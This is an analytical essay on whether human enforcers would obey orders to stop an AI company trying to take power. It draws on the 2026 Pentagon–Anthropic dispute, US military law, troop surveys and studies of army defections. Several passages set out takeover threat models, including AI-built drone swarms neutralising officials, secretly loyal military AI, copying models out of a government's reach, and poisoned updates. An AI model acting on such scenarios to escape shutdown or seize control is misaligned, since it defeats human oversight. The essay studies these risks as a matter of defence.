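# Whether soldiers and officials would obey orders to move against an AI company

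## Why a state's force depends on obedience

A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable AI systems. Some researchers fear that such a company, or the person running it, could use those systems to take control of a country. A common reply is that the state has soldiers and police and the company has none. In March 2026, a reader of Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith's blog, argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not become a dictator without physical weapons. If he tried, the reader wrote, "the military can just cut the power lines to his data centers." Another version of this reply is that the police would simply arrest him.

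The reply rests on four premises:

1. The state has far more force than the company.
2. Its officials would notice that the company was trying to take power.
3. Someone with the authority to do so would order the company stopped.
4. The people who received that order would carry it out, and soon enough to matter.

Each of the first three is open to doubt. On force, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a scenario in which a company's robots secretly build an army of drones, though it acknowledges that raising a military force today is slow, visible and takes a great many people. On noticing, 80,000 Hours' profile *Extreme power concentration* expects those who hold power now to resist newcomers "if they are able to tell what's going on", but says secrecy and the speed of AI progress might prevent that. The profile also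 raises the possibility of AI-run campaigns to sway individual decision-makers, which could affect whether anyone gives the order, but adds that nobody yet knows how well such campaigns would work.

But if the first three premises hold, the outcome depends on the fourth, that the enforcers would obey. People who make the argument seldom state this premise. The enforcers are everyone whose action the order requires, such as soldiers, police officers, prosecutors, civil servants and technicians. No state is known to have sent soldiers against an AI company, so the evidence about what enforcers would do has to come mostly from uprisings, coups and surveys of troops.

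### Weber and Hume on force

The phrase "monopoly on force" comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. His *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defined the state as the community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its territory. Other people may use violence only as far as the state permits, as a licensed security guard does. Because the claim must succeed, a government that owned every tank in the country could still fail to meet the definition if the crews stopped treating its orders as valid.

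Weber went on to name three grounds on which people accept authority: tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader, and belief in the law. A ruler's own staff have two further motives, pay and honour, and Weber thought the fear of losing these was what finally tied them to the ruler. They also don't own their equipment. The modern state supplies the rifle and the office, much as a factory owner supplies the machines, so a soldier who walks away leaves his weapon behind. Civil servants also have a professional ethic. A civil servant may object to an order she thinks wrong, but if her superior insists, her honour lies in carrying it out as if she agreed. Weber said the whole apparatus would collapse without that discipline.

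All of this supports the fourth premise, with one reservation. Salaries and honours are a weaker reason to obey once enforcers begin to doubt that the government will last, because they then have less to lose by disobeying.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", because the governed always outnumber them and so have force on their side. He thought this was true of even the harshest military regimes. A Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects about like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

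Hume divided opinion into two kinds. Opinion of interest is the belief that government is generally beneficial, and that the present one is as good as any other that could easily replace it. Opinion of right is the belief that someone is entitled to power or property. Fear is secondary to both, because a tyrant is one man and can hurt only those within his reach. Everyone else fears him because they expect others to obey him, an expectation Hume called "the presumed opinion of others." A soldier deciding whether to obey must therefore also guess what other soldiers will do, and the outcome of a coup can depend on these guesses.

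### The monopoly on force in the 2026 debate

Both ideas came back in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on the military use of the company's models. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson argued that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have had every incentive to destroy it. Amodei had already likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is going to be that important, Thompson argued, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military, and either the company accepts a subordinate place or the government destroys it or removes Amodei. If an unelected executive decides how such capabilities are used, he wrote, "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it." He granted that current models were nowhere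 near that powerful.

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Smith argued that if a private militia can defeat a state, that state can no longer make laws or protect anyone. Americans may own guns, but they may not own a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. He argued that a company that expects its AI to outmatch such weapons must either submit to the state's monopoly on force or try to overthrow the state.

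These arguments concern what a state has reason to do. They support the third premise but take the fourth for granted, since both essays treat "the government" as one body. Thompson's opening gives a reason to examine the fourth premise more closely. He calls international law fake because the United Nations can enforce nothing unless its members lend it their forces. A president is in a somewhat similar position with the army, since an order achieves nothing until a colonel sends a battalion. But the colonel, unlike a UN member, has spent a career learning to obey and faces punishment for refusing.

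People also disagree about whether the state has the right to use its force this way. In the comments on Noahpinion, Smith insisted that no nation-state will ever willingly give up its monopoly on force. A reader replied that law and constitutional rights constrain the state's use of force, whatever monopoly it holds in theory. Smith may well be correct about states, but an infantry captain could raise the same objection. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes at length, saw the pressure on Anthropic as an attack on private property. In Hume's terms, Ball was setting the right to property against the right to power. Thompson's essay divided its readers in much the same way. John Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, read it as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel, whom Gruber quotes, called it a "full-throated case for fascism".

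Soldiers and officials come from the same public, and some of them would presumably split along similar lines. But that dispute was about a contract, and a company caught trying to seize power would have far fewer defenders.

### A check that works in both directions

The need for obedience is central to Forethought's account of coups. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and these people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. Even attempted military coups are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Forethought fears that advanced AI will remove this check by letting a leader replace people with machines that obey one person.

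In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Davidson said he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own products to stage a coup. One reason he gave was that the weapons need operators, and the military trains them and instils a commitment to the rule of law. Another was that several rival suppliers would have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and having only one to three leading AI firms would weaken the second.

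A lawful government also depends on obedience. A soldier who can refuse to storm a parliament can also refuse to storm a data centre, and training and law can influence which order he refuses but cannot guarantee it. People usually tell stories of refusal as stories of rescue. Dwarkesh's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, a reply to Thompson, cites the East German border guards who would not shoot in 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be false and broke protocol by not passing it on. The essay then concedes that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", a remark about AI systems with moral convictions of their own that applies equally to soldiers.

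The two kinds of refusal also require different things of people. Someone staging a coup needs at least a few soldiers to act, while a company that only wants to keep its data centres running needs the soldiers sent against it to do nothing. Davidson told Filan that a plotter with the secret loyalty of 10% of a force could succeed if the other 90% did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis. He was talking about military AI systems, but he had earlier described a coup by a tenth of a human army that worked the same way. Inaction would leave the company free to carry on with whatever had alarmed the government, though it would not give the company control of the country.

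Needing only a few people can also help the state. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened, and shutting down a building should take fewer people. Even if most of an army refused, one willing unit with one willing engineer might be enough. The company depends on people too. The Noahpinion reader who proposed cutting the power lines also pointed out that Amodei could not secretly rewrite the instructions that steer Anthropic's model, Claude, because hundreds of employees can see them. The reader thought a chief executive who gained power through a model like today's would more likely do it by persuading people than by force, though he found even that far-fetched at present.

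Automation could upset this balance, and it matters whether the company or the state automates first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces all of its employees with AI. When the government moves to break it up, the chief executive has robots build swarms of tiny drones to neutralise key officials. The company has no employees who could refuse orders, while the state still depends on people who can. If the state automated its forces as well, human disobedience would matter much less, and the worry would become whom the machines obey, which could be the company that built them.

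### Refusal, shirking, hesitation and defection

Open refusal is only one way an order can fail. *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups* (Brooks and Pion-Berlin, 2022) collects examples of military dissent from democracies and dictatorships and finds that dissent only sometimes involves defying an explicit command.

Refusal means openly declining to carry out an order. In Bolivia in 2019, huge protests followed reports of irregularities in the presidential vote count. President Evo Morales asked the military to put the protests down, and it refused. When he then suggested he might run in a new election, the military advised him to step aside, and he did.

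Enforcers can also shirk, appearing to comply while they delay, do the minimum or repeatedly ask for clarification. In 1999 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff spent weeks stalling over supplies for NATO to frustrate President Clinton's preference for ground operations against Serbia. Even a military that would never openly defy its president can do this. Shirking is also hard to punish, because a conscientious officer ought to ask whether an order is legal.

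Hesitation is delay by someone who has not yet decided whether to obey, and to an observer it looks much like shirking. When mutinous soldiers took over an army base in Argentina in 1987, the troops sent to crush them slowed their approach. Brooks and Pion-Berlin interpret the slow march as a protest against the order, which would make it shirking, but some of the troops may have been undecided, and the government had no way to tell.

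Defection means abandoning the authority that gave the order, either by standing aside or by joining its opponents. In Georgia in 2003, crowds angry about electoral fraud stormed the parliament. The police stepped out of their way, the army stayed in its barracks, and President Eduard Shevardnadze fled.

Leaders sometimes decide against using force because they expect disobedience. In 1914 the British government was ready to use force to implement Home Rule in Ireland. It backed down after the commander of a cavalry brigade and seventy-five officers threatened to resign rather than take part. The third premise therefore depends on the fourth, because leaders who doubt that their troops will obey may never give the order. This also makes the historical record harder to interpret. If no unit in a country has ever refused an order, the reason may be that its soldiers are obedient or that its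 politicians avoided giving orders they expected soldiers to refuse.

None of these cases involved a company. The orders concerned crowds, fellow soldiers, a foreign war and a political settlement in Ireland. Someone who refuses to fire on demonstrators might not hesitate to switch off a substation that supplies a company.

### When a few hours matter

How much harm a delay does depends on how long the government has. Call T the time between the company's first move and the point after which stopping it no longer works. The order succeeds only if

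time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out < T

and any hesitation adds to the third term. Take some invented numbers. If T is six months and the government needs three weeks to notice, decide and act, a unit that wavers for six hours changes nothing. The government can explain itself, get a court ruling, replace the commander or send somebody else. Even outright refusal by the first unit is a setback it can repair. If T is twenty-four hours and the other steps take twenty, the same six hours lose the contest, and nobody has disobeyed anything.

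T could be short for two reasons. First, the company might be able to copy its systems to sites beyond the government's reach, or bring weapons into use, before anyone arrived. Second, as Davidson explained to Filan, coup plotters try to make their victory look already settled, and a lack of visible resistance in the first hours helps convince everyone else that it is. Soldiers who are only waiting for clarification add to that impression.

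A fast crisis also makes the enforcers easier to influence. If the crisis lasted a day, a company might only need to leave a few of them unsure whether the order was genuine, whereas over six months it would have to keep many people convinced that the government was in the wrong.

The likelihood of such a crisis depends on how capable AI becomes. The scenarios in Forethought's April 2025 report assume systems far more capable than those that existed at the time, and even with them the company spends months inventing technology and building factories before the open clash. A government could withstand a good deal of hesitation if it acted during those months, but not if it waited until the drones were in production.

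## What the order would be, who would receive it and whether it would be lawful

Before sending soldiers to stop an AI company, a government can cancel the company's contracts, take it to court, search its offices, arrest its executives, cut off its electricity or take it over. Each of these requires different people, mostly lawyers, agents and technicians. The United States is the natural example, since most of the leading companies are there.

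### What the government could do

The table lists the main measures, roughly from mildest to most forceful. The numbers are rough guesses for action against one company with one main site.

| Measure | Who must act | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| Ending contracts or blacklisting | Agency heads, lawyers, contracting officers, IT staff, contractors | A few to decide, thousands to carry out |
| Court order | Justice Department lawyers, a judge, the company's managers | Fewer than 20 |
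| Police search | FBI agents, a prosecutor, a magistrate judge, computer specialists | 20 to 100 |
| Arrests | FBI agents, a prosecutor, a judge or grand jury | 10 to 50 |
| Cutting power or network access | Officials, company lawyers, utility or network engineers | 5 to 20 |
| Seizure under emergency powers | The president, a cabinet secretary, lawyers, engineers who can run the systems | Dozens to hundreds |
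| Troops | The president, the Defense Secretary, military lawyers, commanders, soldiers | 100 to 1,000 |

A more forceful measure can need fewer people. Blacklisting takes thousands, because they have to find the company's software in every government system and remove it, so one official who ignores the order makes little difference. Cutting the power to a data centre takes only a handful of people, and the data centre keeps running if the engineer on shift refuses.

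Government lawyers could ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, which the judge can grant without first hearing the company and which lasts up to fourteen days. The company's own managers would then have to act on it. If they ignore the order, the judge can fine or jail them for contempt, and US marshals, who work for the Justice Department, would make the arrests.

To get a search warrant, an agent swears to the facts and a magistrate judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. In an emergency they can do this by phone within hours. But a search is meant to collect evidence, so the company's models would keep running unless the agents also switched off the machines, and they would need specialists to tell them which ones to switch off. Arresting the chief executive might not stop the company either, because other managers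 or the company's AI agents could carry on without him.

The Noahpinion reader's plan to cut the power lines would not need soldiers either, because a utility can disconnect a large customer from its control room. The utility's lawyers would probably want a court order first, because the Energy Secretary's emergency powers are meant to keep electricity flowing. Many data centres also have diesel generators, and some have their own gas turbines, so somebody would still have to go inside. Network access may be easier to cut. AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose engineers could suspend an account in minutes and might then be the most important enforcers. Amazon and Google are also large investors in Anthropic, which would give them a reason to wait for a court order.

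A famous precedent for seizure is President Truman's takeover of most of the country's steel mills in 1952, which was meant to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Without sending troops, his Commerce Secretary ordered the steel companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman had lacked the authority. The Defense Production Act of 1950 would not authorize a seizure either. It lets a president make companies accept government orders and put them ahead of other customers' orders, but Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The Act is also little use for shutting a company down, because it is meant for obtaining the company's products.

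### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic did not go beyond the first row of that table, but it provides the best recent record of American officials receiving orders against an AI company. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military had used Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for terms allowing "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

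On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Lin pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

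The government had a milder option. Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic and the Department of War* (2026), thought the Pentagon should simply cancel the contract and hire a competitor. Competitors were available. Musk's xAI had reportedly just agreed to unrestricted classified use of its model Grok, according to Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*. By May the Pentagon had classified-network agreements with seven AI companies, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* (2026).

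Anthropic refused, and on 27 February the orders came as social media posts. President Trump directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The memo justifying the designation came the following Monday.

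Civilian agencies acted without waiting for the paperwork. The General Services Administration, which runs much of federal purchasing, suspended Anthropic's models that same Friday, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff received a message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", with "Per POTUS" as the reason. Lin found that eight civilian agencies had issued orders to stop using Anthropic's products, most within hours, and that all eight had acted unlawfully.

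The Pentagon moved more slowly. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent the order to senior leaders across the military, who had 180 days to remove the software, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, reports that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify that they had complied. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes some military users delaying the change and others preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute was over. They thought Claude was better than the alternatives. That preference would matter in a more serious conflict too, because a government that depends on a company's products employs many people who would rather keep them.

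The deadline also moved. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. Davies's first memo set the deadline at 2 September, and her second, dated 2 April, moved it to 29 September, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The second memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Lin had temporarily blocked all three of the government's measures a week earlier, which may explain the new wording.

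Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws. In California, Lin issued her temporary block on 26 March, 27 days after the posts. The government appealed but obeyed the block. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond before punishing it. She rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also noted that the Pentagon was still emailing Anthropic that a deal was "very close" the day after signing the designation, and that other parts of the government later worked with the company on its new model, Mythos.

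The court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the second designation, reluctant to manage the military's AI suppliers "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The dissenter, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

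The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. But Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's broader order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case.

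The case shows that officials comply readily when it is easy. Blocking a chatbot takes a few clicks, and officials are normally free to choose their own software. Anthropic also offered to help with the handover. A company trying to take power would presumably be less helpful, and the people ordered to act against it would have to do much more.

### The search of X's offices in Paris

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, thought Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not have taken the same form in Europe. France tried a different measure in February 2026, when the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit searched the French offices of X, the social network that shares an owner with xAI. The prosecutor had opened an investigation into X's algorithms a year earlier and later extended it to Grok's output, including Holocaust denial and sexual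 deepfakes. The gendarmerie's cyber unit took part in the search, and the European police agency Europol helped.

Gendarmes are legally soldiers, but they also police much of France. Going to a data centre with a prosecutor would be ordinary work for a gendarme but exceptional for an American soldier, so the gendarme would have less reason to question whether he was allowed to be there. French law, like American law, forbids soldiers to carry out illegal orders and denies them the defence of obedience if the act was manifestly unlawful.

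The search also shows how little a government can reach when a company's machines are abroad. Police in Paris can question local staff and copy their files, but xAI's main data centres are in Tennessee and Mississippi.

### When American soldiers may act, and when they must refuse

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the US armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has authorised it. So a president could not lawfully send the Army to make arrests in an ordinary criminal case against an AI company. The military may still lend equipment and share information, and the Act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command.

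The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which President George H. W. Bush used during the Los Angeles riots of 1992. A president may send troops if a state asks for help against an insurrection, or if obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The president must first issue a proclamation telling those responsible to disperse. A company that used drones to keep marshals out of its buildings would fit the second condition fairly well, but one that was quietly copying its models to servers overseas might not. However, the Supreme Court has left that judgement largely to the president since 1827.

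The order would then go from the president to the Defense Secretary, to a regional commander and down to a unit. Two articles of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, would apply to the unit's soldiers. Article 90 makes it a crime to wilfully disobey a lawful command from a superior officer. Article 92 covers other lawful orders and also dereliction of duty, so soldiers can be charged under it for shirking as well as for refusing.

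Both articles apply only to lawful orders, but a soldier disobeys at his own risk because military courts presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. They drop that presumption only for a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to commit a crime. Having obeyed such an order is no defence if the soldier knew it was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. A court-martial rejected that defence from Lieutenant William Calley, who said he had orders to kill the villagers of My Lai in Vietnam in 1968.

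An order to surround a data centre while engineers switch it off is far below that threshold. The soldiers at the gate would have no way to judge whether the president had properly invoked the Insurrection Act, and courts often rule on such questions late. In September 2025 a federal judge, Charles Breyer, ruled that the administration's use of troops in Los Angeles that summer had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, but most of the troops had already left.

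### A survey of 818 American troops

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty troops between 13 and 30 June 2025, while that deployment was under way. The political scientists Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, and Geraldine Santoso reported in an article republished by Asia Times that 9% said they would "obey any order", 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) describes the other 80% as understanding their duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law even against orders.

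The researchers also asked troops to describe an unlawful order in their own words. About a quarter wrote about a duty to disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and 8% mentioned immoral orders. Just over 40% gave specific examples. The most common was harming civilians, which 26% mentioned. Others included torturing prisoners and harming US troops.

Troops were less willing to disobey when the researchers described a particular order. Only between a third and a half said they would refuse to torture prisoners, to shoot or starve civilians, or to carry out a nuclear strike on a city. Of those who got the nuclear question first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. In a separate comparison, reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to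 disobey by 8 percentage points.

By their own account, then, many of the troops who know they have a duty to refuse would obey an order to destroy a city. It is harder to say what they would do in practice. Respondents risk nothing by answering a survey, whereas a soldier who refuses a real order faces his commander and perhaps a court-martial. But someone who ticks "obey" on a form might also balk at the real thing. Carpenter called the question of whether troops would actually disobey "murkier", in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Some respondents said they would confront their superiors. Others planned to shirk, for example by asking questions, creating diversions or "becoming violently ill".

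The published results include no question about a company. But the examples troops gave mostly involve hurting people, and guarding a building hurts nobody, so most troops would probably do it. That could change if employees or supporters blocked the gates and troops were ordered to clear them by force. Reminders from a company's lawyers might also have some effect, since asking a few questions about the law first can shift answers by 13 points.

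### Whose doubts would matter

A soldier who is unsure whether an order is lawful is generally safer obeying it, while a government lawyer with the same doubt has good reason to ask for more time. Legal doubt would therefore slow a justified operation mainly before it reached any soldiers. The delay might prevent a mistake, but in a crisis that lasted only a day, a careful lawyer could use up most of the time. Officials could save time by drafting warrants and legal opinions beforehand, though they would have to guess what the company was going to do.

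A president might himself break the law by trying to seize an AI company without any authority, perhaps to use its models against his opponents. To the soldiers, this order would look almost the same as a justified one, since in both cases they would be told to secure a building and let certain people in. The duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders would give little protection, because the order would be illegal only because of its purpose and paperwork.

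Refusal would have to come from people who could see more. The agencies complied quickly in February 2026, which is not encouraging, even though the order required little of them. A leader can also remove lawyers who might object. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. When six Democratic members of Congress told troops in a November 2025 video that they could refuse illegal orders, Trump called it "seditious behavior, punishable by death".

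There was more resistance outside the chain of command. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did 149 former judges and a group of OpenAI and Google employees. The employees may matter most. Soldiers can occupy a data centre, but a leader who wants to use the computers inside needs engineers, and they can refuse too. A government that only wants the computers switched off needs much less help from engineers, so a refusal by a company's staff would probably do more to prevent an unlawful takeover than to obstruct a justified shutdown.

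### Enforcers that never refuse

All of this assumes that the enforcers are human. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, one of which was weapons that kill without human approval. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei's reasons included the hope that a human would refuse or report an illegal order. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* extends the worry to all of government, where a leader depends on people who can refuse, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024. Replacing those people with AI would also remove the friction of a large bureaucracy, which limits what a leader can do.

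The Anthropic dispute suggests how much it matters that people take time to carry out orders. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and Lin's first ruling came within a month. Obedient AI agents might have removed Anthropic's products from every federal system over the first weekend, more than a week before the company filed its lawsuits. Human staff also talk to reporters. CBS News and Breaking Defense both obtained internal memos about the removal, presumably from someone with access to them.

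The same speed would help a government with a good reason to act, so automated enforcement will appeal to well-meaning officials too. Forethought also notes that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, since they leave records that other systems can check. One of its proposals is law-following AI, meaning systems trained to obey the law as well as their instructions. It admits that nobody has settled which laws such a system should follow or how it should judge whether an action would break them. In the Anthropic case, two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about closely related designations within a month of each other. Human officials facing such uncertainty will disagree, and some will hold back. Thousands of copies of one model would probably reach the same answer, so a mistake would go uncorrected.

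Who built the machines would also matter. The judges who upheld the blacklisting thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before approving it. By then the government's lawyers were relying instead on the risk of a "poisoned" update. That risk is a procurement issue for office software, but it would be far more serious in models that served as a state's soldiers and police.

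## What makes soldiers refuse: evidence from uprisings

Uprisings provide evidence of how armies respond to real orders, whereas surveys record only how troops answer questions about imagined ones. Many times over the past century, protesters have overwhelmed the police and a ruler has turned to the army. Some armies opened fire, some stayed in their barracks and a few changed sides. Political scientists have tried to explain why, especially since the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. Their research is the closest thing we have to a record of how soldiers respond to a domestic order that many of them dislike, though an AI company differs from a crowd in several important ways.

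### How much defections matter

Major defections by the security forces make a mass uprising 60% more likely to succeed, according to an estimate from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), cited in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal, 2023). Read literally, this means such defections would raise a 40% chance of success to 64%.

Stephan and Chenoweth had given a much larger figure in a 2008 article, also called *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. They counted a defection only where obedience broke down on a large scale. They estimated that defections multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success by forty-six. If a campaign would otherwise fail four times for every success, this raises its chance of success from 20% to 92%.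 The article says defections made success forty-six times more likely, but the probability cannot have risen that much, because about a quarter of all the nonviolent campaigns succeeded without a major defection. They found no clear effect for violent campaigns.

Soldiers may abandon a government because it is already losing, so neither figure shows that defections cause governments to lose. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that their data could not establish causation.

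Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book misreported some results and that others disappear after reasonable changes to the analysis. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026, and in August they defended their evidence in a working paper listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*. The dispute is about whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones, and defections are only part of it. But the 60% estimate comes from the same body of work, so it is safer to rely on its direction than its size.

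### Seven armies that refused and three that obeyed

*Staying Quartered* (Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, 2014) compares ten crises between 2000 and 2011 to find out why armies refuse orders. In each, at least 100,000 mostly peaceful protesters demanded that the ruler step down, the police could not cope, and the ruler ordered the army to act. The armies of Serbia, Argentina, Georgia, Ukraine, Ecuador, Tunisia and Egypt refused, and all seven presidents were out of office within 8 to 37 days of the first protests. The armies of Bolivia, Iran and Bahrain obeyed, though Bolivia's president still fell.

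The researchers looked for five possible causes in each country.

| Possible cause of refusal | Among the 7 armies that refused | Among the 3 that obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| The army thought that policing protests was not its job | 7 | 0 |
| It put its duty to the people above its duty to the government | 6 | 0 |
| It was unhappy with its pay, equipment or conditions | 5, and 2 in part | 0 |
| The order had no legal basis | 4 | 0 |
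| Splits within the forces made a crackdown risky | 3 | 0 |

Some of these grievances were specific. Serbian soldiers, for example, resented large pay rises for the police. In Ukraine and Georgia, units that were ready to act stood down when they realised they might have to fight other units. In Iran, by contrast, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards said his force's main mission was dealing with internal enemies. Bolivia's army had restored order for presidents many times, and at least one front-line soldier there was shot for refusing.

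Legal authority did not guarantee obedience. Georgia, Egypt and Ecuador all had laws that let the president use troops in an emergency, but their armies refused. Conscription made no consistent difference either, since conscripts obeyed in Iran and Bolivia while volunteers refused in Argentina. Whether the country was a democracy also did not matter. *Mass Protests and the Military* (2018), which covers forty crises in dictatorships from 1946 to 2014, finds that the type of regime matters, as does the army's record of human rights abuses. But it compares dictatorships only with one another, so the two findings about regimes could both be right.

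The table covers only ten cases, and its five causes nearly always appear together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered, as Pion-Berlin and colleagues acknowledge. They also relied partly on armies' own statements, and an army that is about to let a president fall has good reason to say that it serves the people. The causes can also change over time. Bolivia's army obeyed in 2003 but refused Evo Morales in 2019. Between those years, a Bolivian court sent five former commanders to prison over the 2003 killings, which would give generals a reason to hesitate.

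Refusal is also seldom all-or-nothing. Pion-Berlin's later work on Latin America, *Military Dissent and Protest* (2022), found that armies often deploy as ordered and then soften their tactics to protect both themselves and the protesters. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that peaceful campaigns produce more shirking, public criticism of the government and withdrawal of support, while soldiers facing violent campaigns are more likely to desert or switch sides. This may explain why Stephan and Chenoweth, who used a single measure of defection, found no significant difference between peaceful and violent campaigns.

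If the same holds for companies, a government moving against a peaceful one should worry mostly about shirking.

### Why generals and privates decide differently

An order passes through several people with different things to lose. Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, distinguish between the commander, who gets the order from the ruler, and the subordinates, who get it from the commander. Each can stay loyal and use force, resist by joining the other side or staging a coup, or "exit" by staying in barracks or leaving the country. Their evidence includes interviews with more than 100 soldiers and witnesses from Bahrain, Yemen and Syria, according to The Washington Post's *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*.

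Commanders usually obey at the start of an uprising. They already belong to the elite, and nobody yet knows whether the uprising will succeed, so they prefer limited but certain rewards to a gamble on something better. Their subordinates have less to protect. Many have poor prospects of promotion, and they are the ones who shoot and get shot at. But they also have much less freedom to act on their views, so whether they obey depends largely on whether their superiors can watch and punish them.

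Soldiers' obedience differed across the three countries. In Bahrain, a small country where officers could easily monitor their men, virtually everyone obeyed. In Yemen, General Ali Mohsen waited until the president looked weaker and then joined the opposition. His soldiers followed him, partly because he paid their salaries directly. In Syria, the top officers stayed loyal and at first used the intelligence services to control the lower ranks, but they lost that control as the war went on, and many soldiers left.

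This account fits Tunisia and Egypt less well, because there the military leadership itself backed away from the president within weeks. Nepstad (2013) suggests a possible reason in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, arguing that troops who get nothing from a regime are more likely to defect, but will still stay if they think the state is strong enough to survive. A general who expects the president to fall may think it safer to abandon him.

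An operation against a data centre would resemble Bahrain more than Syria. A few hundred soldiers would work at one site for a few hours, with officers close by. A private who disliked the order could do little except work slowly. A colonel could stall more easily, for instance by waiting for a second unit.

### Coup-proofing and the choice of unit

Rulers who fear their own armies take measures to prevent coups, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. These measures also affect how the army treats a crowd, and Grewal describes three of them.

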